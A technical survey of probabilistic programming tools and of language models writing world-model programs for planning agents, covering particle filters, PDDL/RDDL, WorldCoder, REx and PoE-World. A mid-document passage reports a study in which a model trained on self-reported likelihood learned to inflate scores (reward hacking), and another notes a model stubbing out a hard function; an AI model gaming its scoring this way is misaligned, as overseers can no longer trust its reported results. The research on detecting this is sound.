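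Particle filtering fails when no copy resembles the truth. Ten doors, each equally likely to be locked or unlocked, have 1,024 possible patterns, and there is a 38% chance that none of 1,000 random copies has the true one. Duplication also can't produce new values for quantities that never change, such as a sticking rate, so after enough rounds all the copies may share one rate, even if it is wrong. Adding MCMC moves restores some variety but takes more computation. Belle points out that Monte Carlo methods in general offer guarantees only in the limit of many samples and have difficulty with improbable observations.

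Variational inference turns conditioning into an optimisation problem. The modeller picks a family of simple distributions q, often normal distributions, and the engine adjusts q to maximise

E_q[log P(data, z) − log q(z)],

where z stands for the hidden variables and E_q is an average over values drawn from q. This quantity falls short of log P(data) by exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior, a measure of how badly q fits. Maximising it therefore finds the best fit in the family, usually much faster than MCMC can produce a good sample.

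Even the best-fitting distribution may be misleading. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be near either of two points 10 metres apart, with a standard deviation of 1 metre around each. A single normal distribution that covers only one point has a divergence of about 0.7. One wide enough to match the overall mean and variance has a divergence of about 3.7, because it puts a lot of probability on the empty space between the points. The engine therefore selects the narrow distribution, and the estimate of the robot's position is too certain. NumPyro's simplest automatic option also treats the hidden variables as independent. Another option uses a joint normal distribution, which can represent correlations but still has only one peak.

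### The main tools

| Tool | Host language | Main engines | Use in a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyro | Python (PyTorch) | Variational inference, HMC, enumeration | Flexible simulation code, possibly with neural parts |
| NumPyro | Python (JAX) | NUTS, variational inference, enumeration | Fast fitting on GPUs; awkward for random loops |
| Gen | Julia | Customisable SMC and MCMC | Hidden state and changing structure; takes more design work |
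| GenJAX | Python (JAX) | Customisable SMC and MCMC | Many parallel particles; prefers fixed structure |
| Stan | Own language | NUTS, optimisation, variational inference | Fitting continuous unknowns from a fixed dataset |
| PyMC | Python | NUTS, other MCMC, SMC | Fitting from Python, with some discrete unknowns |
| Turing.jl | Julia | HMC and particle methods, in combination | Mixed discrete and continuous unknowns |
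| WebPPL | JavaScript | Enumeration, MCMC, SMC | Small models with random branching |
| Anglican | Clojure | SMC and MCMC | Programs with random control flow |
| ProbLog | Prolog-style rules | Compilation | Discrete rules about objects and relations |
| BLOG | Own language | Sampling | Unknown numbers of objects |
| RxInfer | Julia | Message passing | Streaming data with a fixed model structure |

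Message passing, RxInfer's method, breaks the calculation into small updates between neighbouring variables, so new data can change the belief without a full rerun.

The large statistical tools are all in active development. Stan's developers released version 2.39 on 19 May (Stan, 2026). Its main addition, the embedded Laplace approximation, replaces a block of continuous hidden variables with a normal distribution around their most probable values. In *Planning the 2.40 release* (2026), the developers scheduled version 2.40 for September, and in mid-November the software index Ecosyste.ms listed that version as about two months old.

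PyMC has changed more. According to its release notes on NewReleases, version 6.0 changed the default backend, the software that does the calculations. It also switched to a faster NUTS sampler called nutpie for users who have it installed. PyMC has since reached version 6.3. CERN's *pytensor 3.3.8* (2026) page lists a 7 November update to PyTensor, the library PyMC is built on. NumPyro is at version 0.22, and its developers still warn users to expect bugs and changes to the interface.

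A modeller can combine tools. For example, one could estimate the sticking rate in Stan, copy it into an ordinary Python transition program and track the lock with a particle filter. Engines are also becoming less tied to particular languages. Walnutpie, a sampler described in the blog post *7 1/2 Schools*, accepts models written in Stan, PyMC, NumPyro or plain Python if the hidden variables are continuous.

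### Languages made for actions and planning

Unlike statistical languages, the languages that planning researchers designed have built-in notions of action and reward. The robotics survey *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) traces the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) to a 1998 planning competition. PDDL describes when an action is possible and what it changes. Probabilistic PDDL lets an action have alternative effects, each with a probability. For example, pushing an unlocked door might open it with probability 0.9. Because Probabilistic PDDL attaches changes to actions, it is awkward for modeling things that happen regardless of what the agent does, such as zombies wandering about.

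The Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language (RDDL), introduced for the competition's 2011 track on uncertainty, gives each state variable its own rule instead. The door looks like this, where a prime marks the next value and `KronDelta` means "with certainty":

```
locked' = KronDelta(locked);
open'   = if (open) then KronDelta(true)
          else if (push ^ ~locked) then Bernoulli(0.9)
          else KronDelta(false);
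```

A full description also declares the variables, the reward and the particular problem to solve. RDDL can represent partial observability and simultaneous actions.

RDDL's format is regular enough for software to turn a description into a simulator, as *pyRDDLGym* (2022) does. It also includes a planner that improves plans by following gradients. Conditions such as "the robot's position is greater than 5" have no useful gradient, so the planner replaces them with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. This makes optimisation possible, but near the threshold the planner treats the condition as partly true. *Using Experience Classification for Training Non-Markovian Tasks* (2023) identifies pyRDDLGym as the official evaluation system for the 2023 competition.

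The regular format also limits what people can write. *Towards Plug'n Play Task-Level Autonomy for Robotics Using POMDPs and Generative Models* (2022) points out that RDDL has no loops, so it can't express "draw a position until you find a free one". At that time it didn't support random initial states either, so the `initial_state` function of the Tiger program would have needed a workaround, such as an extra first step that places the tiger. The paper describes robot skills in ordinary code instead, which also made sampling much more efficient for the planner. However, the 2025 survey notes that it may be hard to recover a specific transition probability from code that only generates samples.

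Other systems start from logic. *Bridging Commonsense Reasoning and Probabilistic Planning via a Probabilistic Action Language* (Wang, Zhang and Lee, 2019) describes a system that compiles causal rules into a POMDP that standard solvers can process. One example is a delivery robot that mishears requests and has to decide when to ask again. The paper also cites an earlier system that used commonsense knowledge to limit a planner to 60 states, when listing every combination of attributes would have produced more than 2⁶⁹.

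HYPE and ALLEGRO, the two systems in Belle's overview, allow continuous quantities and unknown objects. HYPE extends ProbLog with a time index on each statement. A rule can define an object's position after a move as a draw from a normal distribution centred one unit further along. HYPE plans by combining logical deduction with importance sampling, which draws samples from a convenient distribution and reweights them to correct for its difference from the target distribution. Belle considers HYPE best suited to problems with a fixed number of steps.

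ALLEGRO extends GOLOG, a language for controlling robots with programs that can loop and leave some choices open. It separates what the agent intends from what happens. In `move(x, y, z)`, the agent chooses the distance y, but the object x moves a distance z drawn from a distribution around y. ALLEGRO also accepts incomplete beliefs. A belief can state that something is on the table with probability 0.6 without saying what, or state only that this probability is above zero. A robot might realistically know no more than that, but a planner can't calculate a single expected reward from "above zero" without further assumptions.

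### Does a language model need a probabilistic language?

Curtis and colleagues had a language model write Pyro programs, but they used little of what Pyro offers. Their states, actions and observations are all discrete, and a particle filter updates the belief. Their observation function for the Tiger problem makes a single random draw, which an ordinary Python function could also make.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues had more success with deterministic Python plus added noise than with probabilistic programs (see the previous section). Khan and colleagues considered PDDL for their survival game, but describing the game's complex state in it took so much text that experiments cost more. They also found that language models had much more trouble writing the program in probabilistic PDDL, probably because their training data contained so little of it. The laws they wrote in Python still return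 probability distributions, so their experience is a reason to avoid rare notations, not probabilistic models.

Both findings date from 2025, and newer models are more fluent. Xu and colleagues asked nine models to each write 45 NumPyro programs from scratch, given neutral task descriptions. Depending on the model, 74% to 100% of the programs ran. Of those that ran, 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 47% (GPT-4o-mini) were statistically wrong, for example because they assumed too little variation in counts. Tests of whether the code ran and returned valid numbers caught none of these errors.

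Newer models did not always do better. All of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs ran, but 24% of them were wrong, compared with 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1's error rate was almost the same as GPT-4.1's. With at most 45 programs per model, differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance. More importantly, the descriptions gave no hint of the right distribution, so a sensible first guess could be wrong for the data. A model writing plain Python would have had to make the same guess. The experiment also used standard statistical tasks rather than transition programs and didn't compare NumPyro with Python, so it can't show which language is better. It does suggest that models now have less trouble with NumPyro's syntax than with choosing the right distribution.

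Some systems from 2026 still leave much of the probability to other software. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes all four components of a POMDP, but its observation code is usually deterministic. The system adds noise by giving each possible observation a weight proportional to exp(−d/κ), where d is its distance from the predicted observation and κ sets the tolerance for mismatch. Results improved with more capable language models, but the noise still came from this fixed formula.

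Another reason to keep scoring separate from the generated code is that many probabilistic languages let a program add arbitrary terms to its own score. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write PyMC programs and rewarded it with the likelihood that each program reported. Within the first few steps of both training runs, the model wrote programs that inflated this figure.

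One such trick is to add two copies of the same distribution. If the door program does this, it reports 2 × 0.63 = 1.26 for an open door and 2 × 0.37 = 0.74 for a shut one. Both scores have doubled, but the predictions are no better. Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking as producing scores that do not sum (or integrate) to 1 over all possible datasets. They proved that a restricted language can rule it out and built checkers for Stan and PyMC on the same principles. The PyMC checker rejected all 20 exploits they tested and accepted a program that contained none.

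Plain Python can provide similar protection if the generated code returns only a prediction and trusted software turns that prediction into a normalised distribution, as in PoE-World. This is probably the better default when a language model writes a small, mostly discrete world model. A full probabilistic language is worth the extra effort when the program has continuous unknowns to fit, or when several outcomes depend on a hidden cause that added noise can't represent.

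## Having a language model write the program

Someone who writes a transition program by hand already has a good idea of how the environment works. A learning agent starts with a record of states, actions and outcomes, and needs a program that explains it. Many programs will, so the agent also needs a way to rank them. Bayes' rule provides one:

P(program | data) ∝ P(data | program) × P(program),

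where ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior usually favours short programs. If writing a program down takes n bits, its prior is proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit halves it.

Suppose an agent tries a door ten times and it opens eight times. A "chance program" in which the door opens with probability 0.8 gives this record a likelihood of 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067. But the agent was carrying a key on exactly the eight successful tries. A "key program", in which the door opens if and only if the agent holds the key, fits all ten tries and has a likelihood of 1. If the key program is 4 bits longer, its prior is 1/16 of the chance program's, and the posterior odds are

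(1 × 1/16) / 0.0067 ≈ 9.3,

or about 9 to 1 in favour of the key program.

An outcome can therefore look random because the program leaves out a condition. An agent that used the chance program would expect to get through the door without the key four times in five, but it would never get through. It is worth checking whether some recorded feature separates the successes from the failures before adding a random draw to a transition program.

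The result depends on how much data there is. After five tries with one failure, the chance program's likelihood is 0.08, still slightly better than the key program's handicap of 1/16. The result also depends on the 4 bits needed to pick one condition out of 16. With 1,000 equally plausible features, picking one would take about 10 bits, and the chance program would win by about 7 to 1. This is sensible, because a feature that is true at random half the time matches all ten outcomes with probability 1/1,024, so we should expect about one accidental match among 1,000 such features.

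The agent can also experiment by trying the door without the key. If the door stays shut, the odds for the key program rise from 9:1 to about 47:1. If it opens, the key program is wrong.

### Finding the structure and fitting the numbers

The comparison was too kind to the chance program, because the value 0.8 came from the same ten tries. A learner has to find a program's structure (which conditions and random draws it contains) and also fit its numbers. To compare structures fairly, one can average the likelihood over all the values that the number might have had. If every opening rate r from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, this gives

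∫ r⁸(1 − r)² dr = 1/495 ≈ 0.002,

and the key program wins by about 31 to 1.

A language model can propose the program's structure, for example by suggesting that a key might matter, but an optimiser is better suited to fitting the constants because it can test thousands of values in the time a language model takes to suggest one. *VisualPatchWorld* divides the work this way. With numerical optimisation fitting the constants, its results rose from 12.8% to 92.3% on PushT, a block-pushing task, and from 88.5% to 98.9% on an arm-reaching task. The method can also send the structure back to the language model for revision, which matters when no choice of constants would fit.

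### Where the prior comes from

EMPA, the 2021 game-learning agent from the first section, searched for programs in a fixed game-description language. If its 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games were all equally likely at the start, singling out one would take about 125 bits of evidence. A fixed language keeps the search finite, but it contains no correct program for a game whose rules it can't express. Python removes that limit but allows infinitely many programs, most of them absurd, so the search has to rely much more on the prior to narrow the possibilities.

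A language model can supply this prior, because it assigns a probability to any piece of source code. Chan and Cotterell (2026) use one this way in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*. Their system samples programs from a language model, discards those that contradict the known examples, and weights the rest. It then groups programs that give the same outputs on a fixed set of test inputs, since two differently written programs may do the same thing. To choose between the groups, it queries the correct output for the input expected to reduce its uncertainty most. For example, if four groups have equal weight and each gives a different output on some input, querying that input is enough to choose between them. The system stops when one group holds more than half the weight.

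Chan and Cotterell prove that this takes few questions if the prior is reasonable. If the correct group starts with probability 1/1,000 and every answer carries at least one bit of information, nine questions are enough to stop. The result can still be wrong if an incorrect group started with a higher probability than the correct one and agrees with every answer so far.

This happened often in the experiments, which used 1,114 hidden Python functions and six language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the group with the most prior weight was correct far less often than its weight implied. An agent with such an overconfident prior would stop experimenting too early. In most settings, the method still beat a language model that chose its own questions. With ten starting examples, accuracy rose from 11% to 33% with Olmo3-7B and from 30% to 42% with Qwen2.5-32B, but fell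 from 26% to 23% with Ministral-8B. These models are small by late-2026 standards, and the targets were ordinary functions, so it is unclear how overconfident a current frontier model would be about the rules of an environment.

### Propose, run, compare and repair

Most systems ask a language model for one program and repair it repeatedly, rather than computing a posterior over programs. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes one such system. The agent first acts at random to collect some experience. It then gives a language model, GPT-4 in the paper's tests, a random sample of the recorded transitions and requests Python code that reproduces them. It runs the code on every recorded state and action and compares the predictions with the record. If any differ, it gives the model the faulty code and some of the failed cases and requests a repair. Once the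 program matches the whole record, the agent plans with it. If a new observation contradicts the program, the agent starts repairing it again.

World models are hard to write mostly because they have many special cases, so repair suits them. A program may need rules for many kinds of object, but a few examples are usually enough to work out each rule, and most rules don't need clever algorithms.

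WorldCoder also requires its program to imply that some sequence of actions leads to a reward, which Bayes' rule does not require. Otherwise, before the agent has earned any reward, a program with no rewards would fit the record perfectly and give the planner nothing to aim for. For example, if the task is to open a door with a key and the agent hasn't yet found the key, the language model might write a program that rewards touching the key. That guess may be false, but it sends the agent toward the key, which it needs, and the result can be used to correct the program.

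Tang and colleagues prove that such an agent reaches its goal within D × (K + 1) actions. D is the number of steps between the two states farthest apart, and K is the largest number of independent counterexamples the agent could need to correct its program. With D = 20 and K = 10, the limit is 220 actions. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, the planner is perfect, and the language model always finds a program that meets both requirements.

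On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built a working model from its first 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. The language model's training data almost certainly included information about the game, but when the language model chose the moves directly, it solved only 15% of basic levels. WorldCoder spent about $15 on language-model calls and could then play without making more.

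### Which program to repair next

After a few rounds, the loop has a collection of faulty programs. Always repairing the best one can waste many model calls on a program that repairs never fix, and starting afresh every time discards progress. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) treats this choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and has to divide the available pulls between trying new machines and playing the ones that have done well. In REx, the paper's algorithm, each program is a machine, a pull is one attempted repair, and the payout is a program that passes every test.

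REx represents its uncertainty about a program's payout rate with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over numbers between 0 and 1:

Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N).

h is the fraction of tests that the program passes, N is the number of failed attempts to repair it, and C sets the weight given to h. REx draws one number from each program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest number, a method called Thompson sampling. The new program joins the collection, and N goes up by one for the program that REx tried to repair.

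The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). With C = 10, a program that passes 80% of its tests starts with a mean of 9/12 = 0.75, and one that passes 60% starts with 7/12 ≈ 0.58. After four failed repairs of the first program and none of the second, the first program's mean falls to 9/16 ≈ 0.56, so REx will choose the second slightly more often. These means are priorities, not real success rates, since a program that passes 80% of its tests may need one small correction or a complete rewrite.

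REx needed about half as many model calls as the strongest alternative on hard programming-contest problems, and between a half and a fifth as many on a software-verification task. It did not reduce the number of calls on introductory programming problems. Given a large enough budget, it usually solved only modestly more problems than the alternatives, so its main benefit is needing fewer calls. WorldCoder uses REx to choose which programs to repair. Its h measures how much of the record a program explains and, once the program explains all of it, whether the program also allows a path to reward.

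GIF-MCTS, which Dainese and colleagues introduced in the same year, also learns Python world models but searches for them with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of options and concentrates on promising branches. The language model generates, improves and fixes programs using feedback from trajectories recorded in the true environment (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026, *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*). Tang, Hu and colleagues argue that standard tree search suits this problem poorly, because any program has endlessly many possible repairs and following a branch to its end takes many expensive language model calls.

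*Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) describes CodeTriage, a more recent method that makes the choice using the content of each proposed edit, whereas REx uses only a test score and a count of failures. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) argues that a language model shown its past errors already does something like Thompson sampling, because its training data include many software projects in which failed attempts precede a fix. The repair loop would then be closer to Bayesian inference than it looks, but the evidence is indirect. As feedback accumulated, the generated programs stayed varied while the model's apparent uncertainty shrank.

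### Why exact repair fails on random data

WorldCoder requires its program to reproduce every recorded transition, which is impossible if the same state and action have led to different results. Suppose a door opens at random 80% of the time and has opened on 80 of 100 tries. The best deterministic program predicts that it always opens, so the loop returns the other 20 tries to the language model as counterexamples to fix. No repair can work, because nothing in the program's input distinguishes those 20 tries from the rest.

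A clock in the state can make things worse, because the language model can then write a list of exceptions, such as "stays shut at steps 7, 12 and 31", that passes every test but predicts nothing about the next try. Bayes' rule would penalise the list for its length. Each step number from 1 to 100 takes about 6.6 bits, so 20 exceptions take about 133 bits, while the chance program's likelihood penalty for the whole record is only 72 bits. A loop that checks only for mismatches would accept the list because it ignores length.

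Allowing some noise around the program's predictions, as PoE-World does, removes the need for exceptions, but it also makes it easier for the learner to stop searching too soon. In the ten-try example, a rule that the door always opens, with 20% noise added, fits the record fairly well, and a learner that accepts a fairly good fit will never test whether the key matters. Requiring an exact fit is useful in a deterministic environment, because every mismatch there has a cause that the program has left out.

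### How far stronger models have come

Recent puzzle games are a good setting for exact repair. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has up to seven actions, but nobody tells it the rules or the goal. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a workspace for its program, a tool that replays the full record and lists every mismatch, and tools for searching for plans inside the program. Unlike in WorldCoder, which follows a fixed procedure, the language model decides when to experiment, revise the code or act.

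Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games with Claude Fable 5, compared with 58.7% for the same model in Claude Code, where it could also keep notes and run code. The score combines the levels completed with the number of actions used, and a score of 100% matches people playing for the first time. Schema finished every game in fewer actions than the human baseline and used 57% as many overall. With Claude Opus 4.8, Schema scored 86.1% and Claude Code scored 45.4%. The games had been public for at least two months when these models came out, so their training data may have included some of them, but that can't explain the gap between two setups that use the same model.

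Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the system and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions. The full system scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with notes in prose lowered this to 58.8%, and removing the replay tool lowered it to 62.3%. In one game without the tool, a repair improved predictions on the current level but cut the program's agreement with the whole record from 97.7% to 65.2%. Removing the check that stops a plan when a prediction fails caused the largest drop, to 52.4%, so part of Schema's success comes from how it uses the program, not just how it writes the program.

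On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, Schema's advantage shrank as the model reasoned for longer. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of 21 games with Schema and 11 without it. At maximum effort, it won 21 with Schema and 19 without it. In the much longer MazeBench, Schema's program had about 2,000 lines after 20,000 actions, while a version that kept notes in prose had more than 6,000. The program also stayed usable. Schema learned early on that a player slides across ice until something stops the slide, and about 25,000 actions later it used that rule to find a 38-step route through a new room.

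Several other groups built similar systems, including Tycho, for ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. Together, the results are strong evidence that current models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar deterministic game by writing and testing code. Zeng and colleagues define the environment's transition function as deterministic, and their replay tool checks for exact agreement, so these results don't show how well the same models would distinguish chance from conditions missing from the program.

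### Writing a model from a description

Sometimes an agent has a description of its environment in words but no experience of it yet. If the description is a complete set of rules, a language model can translate it into a simulator. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 system by Lehrach and colleagues that turns a game's written rules into Python code that a planner can search. Everyday descriptions are harder to translate because they omit most of the relevant facts.

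The first section described rational meaning construction, a 2023 translation method by Wong, Grand and colleagues. It handled cases where the text spelled out the necessary structure. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) extends it with a Model Synthesis Architecture, which also has to supply the background knowledge.

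One of their examples concerns a tug-of-war tournament in which Kay beats Avery in the first match but pulls a shoulder muscle. The language model first translates the observations and questions into code. In slightly shortened form, the sentence about Kay becomes:

```
condition(pulled_muscle({athlete: 'kay', match: 1}) &&
          beat({team1: ['kay'], team2: ['avery'], match: 1}))
```

Neither `pulled_muscle` nor `beat` is defined yet. The language model writes eight versions of the missing background in plain English, for example that stronger athletes tend to try harder and that an injury weakens an athlete in later matches. With each version, it lists which variables depend on which. It then scores the eight versions and keeps the best.

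From that version, it writes a full WebPPL program that defines every function mentioned in the earlier code. In the published example, each athlete has a 5% chance of a pulled muscle in each match, and an injured athlete pulls with 70% of normal strength. The system accepts the program if it runs and returns an answer. The inference engine then answers the questions using only the runs that agree with the observations. This can be slow because an observed injury alone rules out 19 runs in 20. The researchers reduced the number of accepted samples from 1,000 to 500 in the experiment with such details.

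Three experiments compared the system's answers with people's. In the first, 78 participants read detailed accounts of how tug-of-war, canoe racing and a biathlon work, followed by some results, and judged each athlete's strength, their effort or shooting accuracy, and who would win new matches. In the second, 80 participants judged the same 18 scenarios with most of the explanation removed. In the third, 20 people invented new details, such as an energy drink or an injury, and another 20 judged nine scenarios that included these details. Each participant gave five answers per question to show how uncertain they were. The system used Llama-3.1-70B and built ten separate programs per scenario to imitate ten participants.

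Its judgments generally matched people's about as closely as the judgments of one half of the participants matched those of the other half. The same language model without a program matched people less well, whether it answered directly or reasoned step by step first, and the difference was largest in the third experiment. One apparent reason is that the language model alone overreacted to surprises. After a single loss by a fast athlete, it sometimes reversed its judgment of who was faster, although the other results supported the original judgment. A program with explicit strength and effort variables can explain such a loss as one bad day.

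The third experiment is the most relevant to unfamiliar situations, but it is also the smallest, and Wong and colleagues chose its nine details from 81 that participants had written. The system could not handle information about what happened before or after a match until the researchers added an example with a suitable function to the prompt. They expect newer reasoning models to give better direct answers and write better programs, so the gap between the two methods may have changed.

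Agreement with people is also the wrong test for planning. The 5% and 70% in the injury example are the language model's guesses, and no data corrected them. The programs don't take actions as input, so they answer questions about a situation but don't predict the effects of an agent's own choices. An agent could use this method to draft a transition program, then fit the numbers and repair the rules from experience.

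### Training small models to write simulators

Repair loops can require many calls to an expensive model. Serapio and colleagues tried to train Qwen2.5-3B, which is small and cheap to run, to write game simulators in one attempt. They trained it on 23 games and tested it on seven others. They first trained the model to imitate correct programs, then used reinforcement learning on programs it wrote itself, with automatic tests providing the reward. The tests checked whether the code had the required functions, ran without errors during random play, followed the rules in sample games, and handled hidden information correctly.

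The average score rose from 47.3% to 53.2%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o, an older frontier model. These averages overstate every model's ability, because code can pass many of the tests without simulating the right game. On the tests of the actual rules, the small model improved from 8.5% to 14.4%, and GPT-4o reached 34%. A frontier model wrote the sample games for those tests, so some of the expected answers may be wrong. Imitation alone sometimes made the code worse. On Gin Rummy, for example, the score for basic correctness fell from 49.7% to 31.4%, because the model forced the game into patterns from its training examples.

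Hidden information was the hardest part. For card games, each simulator needed a function that takes what one player has seen and samples a full history of the game consistent with it. This function performs conditioning, and the model had to write it from scratch for each game. The small trained model passed 5.3% of the tests of this function, and GPT-4o passed 14%. In several programs, the small model wrote a comment saying the function was too difficult and made it return something simple, such as the last action. In a probabilistic programming language, the inference engine would have provided a general version of the function.

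## Building the model from many small parts

WorldCoder and most of the other repair loops in the previous section write one program for the whole environment. When the program makes a wrong prediction, the language model has to find the faulty rule and change it without breaking the rest. The alternative is to write many small programs, called laws, that each predict one aspect of the next state, and to combine their predictions with a formula. A learner can then test, reweight or delete each law on its own.

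### Why small laws are easier to find

Suppose an environment has 20 rules and a language model gets each one right 80% of the time. A program containing all 20 is correct with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, so getting a correct one takes about 87 complete programs on average. If the data can test each rule separately, each rule takes 1.25 attempts on average, so all 20 take about 25 short attempts. The gap is smaller in practice because repair loops keep the rules that already work. Still, in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, a model with 7 billion parameters that wrote whole programs began to fail beyond about eight interacting rules. The paper lists building programs from parts as a next step.

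Small laws also let the learner delay choosing between explanations. Suppose a player's speed changes while the player is touching both a ladder and an unidentified object. A single program has to attribute the change to one or the other, but a collection of laws can include both explanations until later data show which one predicts better.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared WorldCoder with PoE-World, which builds its model from small laws, on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In the game, the player climbs ladders and jumps over skulls to reach a key. WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100 lines. It let the player fly around the map and included an ability to fire bullets, which the game doesn't have. PoE-World produced more than 4,000 lines and captured how platforms and ladders limit the player's movement.

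In 2025, researchers using GPT-4o concluded that writing a world model as a single program is intractable even for Atari games. That now looks too pessimistic. *Mind-Studio* (2026) describes a system that writes runnable world models for Montezuma's Revenge and three other Atari games, and Schema kept a 2,000-line program working through a long maze game. The better argument for small laws today is that they give the learner a simple way to handle chance and to discount a bad law without rewriting the others.

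### Multiplying predictions

The usual way to combine laws is a product of experts, where "expert" is another word for a law. For each possible value v of an observable, it multiplies the probabilities that the laws give to v, each raised to a weight θ:

p(v) = p₁(v)^θ₁ × p₂(v)^θ₂ × … / Z.

Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible values, so the results add up to 1.

Suppose a zombie can move left, stay or move right. One law gives these outcomes probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and has weight 1. Another gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and has weight 0.5. Raising the second law's probabilities to the power 0.5 gives (0.447, 0.775, 0.447). Multiplying these by the first law's probabilities gives (0.313, 0.155, 0.045). Dividing by their sum, 0.513, gives about (0.61, 0.30, 0.09). If the second law had weight 1, the result would be (0.50, 0.43, 0.07). If it had weight 0, the result would be the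 same as the first law's prediction.

A law that doesn't concern the zombie can return a uniform distribution. This multiplies every outcome by the same number, which cancels when Z rescales the result. Averaging the first law with 99 uniform distributions would instead give (0.337, 0.332, 0.331), and the useful prediction would be lost. A model with hundreds of laws, only a few of which concern any one observable, therefore needs something like a product.

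Because the laws' predictions are multiplied, an outcome that one law gives probability zero stays at zero whatever the other laws predict, so PoE-World adds some noise to every prediction. Duplicated laws also make the model overconfident. Two copies of the first law, each with weight 1, would give (0.91, 0.07, 0.02), as if the second copy were new evidence. Giving each copy a weight of 0.5 would restore the original prediction, which is one reason to fit all the weights together.

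A product can also turn conflicting deterministic laws into a random prediction. Suppose a zombie can go left, go right or stay still. One law predicts left and another predicts right, and each assigns probability 0.9 to its own prediction and 0.05 to each of the other two outcomes. With equal weights of 1, the combined probabilities are about 0.49 for left, 0.49 for right and 0.03 for staying still.

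### How PoE-World writes and weights its laws

PoE-World, published in May 2025, starts from a recorded demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames. The demonstration shows the game's main mechanics but not how to win, and the one for Montezuma's Revenge earns no points.

Ten modules then prompt GPT-4o with short stretches of the recording. Each module concentrates on one kind of change, such as how objects move by themselves or what happens when they touch. The prompt lists the changes to only one type of object, which keeps the laws separate. GPT-4o first suggests causes in English, then turns each suggestion into a Python function. In simplified form, one of the laws for Montezuma's Revenge is:

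```
def drift_on_belt(player, action):
    if action == "NOOP" and player.touches("conveyor belt"):
        player.velocity_x = -1
```

A law can also cover several frames. One law for jumping sets the player's vertical velocity to −6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6 and 9 over seven consecutive frames.

After adding noise to each law's output, as described earlier, the system calculates the product separately for each attribute of each object. This makes Z practical to compute. With 20 attributes that can each take 10 values, a single Z for the whole scene would be a sum over 10²⁰ combinations, while separate Zs need only 200 terms in total. However, this approach requires the model to treat the attributes as independent of one another given the history.

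The next step is to choose the weights that give the recorded frames the highest likelihood. Suppose a law predicts that an enemy turns left, and the system converts this to 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right. If no other law concerns this attribute, the combined probability of left is

0.9^θ / (0.9^θ + 0.1^θ).

If the enemy turns left 75% of the time, the best weight is 0.5, which makes this probability exactly 0.75. The best weight is 1 if the enemy turns left 90% of the time and 0 if it turns left 50% of the time. The initial noise level was arbitrary, and fitting the weight replaces it with the law's actual reliability.

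With many laws, the slope of the log-likelihood in the direction of weight θᵢ is

Σ [log pᵢ(observed value) − E log pᵢ(v)],

where the sum runs over the recorded predictions and E is an average over values v drawn from the current combined model. The weight should rise as long as the law scores the real outcomes better than it scores the model's simulated ones. The log-likelihood is also concave in the weights, so the optimiser can't get stuck on a local peak. PoE-World uses L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, with a penalty on large weights. It deletes any law whose weight falls below 0.01 and repeats the process when the agent collects new data. A run took about eight hours and used up to $20 of language-model calls.

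### What the hard constraints do

The laws for Montezuma's Revenge describe landing only roughly, as a general downward path that can leave the player's feet slightly inside a platform. PoE-World therefore also learns hard constraints, which are functions that check a predicted scene and return true or false. The four it learned for this game require the player's feet to be level with the top of a platform or conveyor belt, or the player's body to be centred on a ladder or rope.

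A scene is allowed if it satisfies at least one of the constraints. Requiring all of them would rule out scenes that do occur, because a player climbing down a ladder can overlap the platform attached to it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues think requiring every constraint would work better in the real world, where solid objects don't overlap. The weight fitting leaves out the constraints, because a true-or-false check has no useful gradient.

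With the constraints, the agent reached the key in five of nine tries, compared with two of nine without them. In a rearranged version of the game, it succeeded in four tries with them and two without. With so few tries, chance could explain the difference. The model predicted 31% of next frames correctly with the constraints and 30% without them. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that the constraints make a bad prediction usable for planning many steps ahead, even though they don't make it correct.

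### Results on two Atari games

The main baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, without a world model. The experiments also included the altered games Pong-Alt, which has three balls and three opponents, and Montezuma-Alt, which has more skulls and ladders in a new layout. A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's when one side reaches 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scores 100 for reaching the key.

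| Agent | Pong | Pong-Alt | Montezuma | Montezuma-Alt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |

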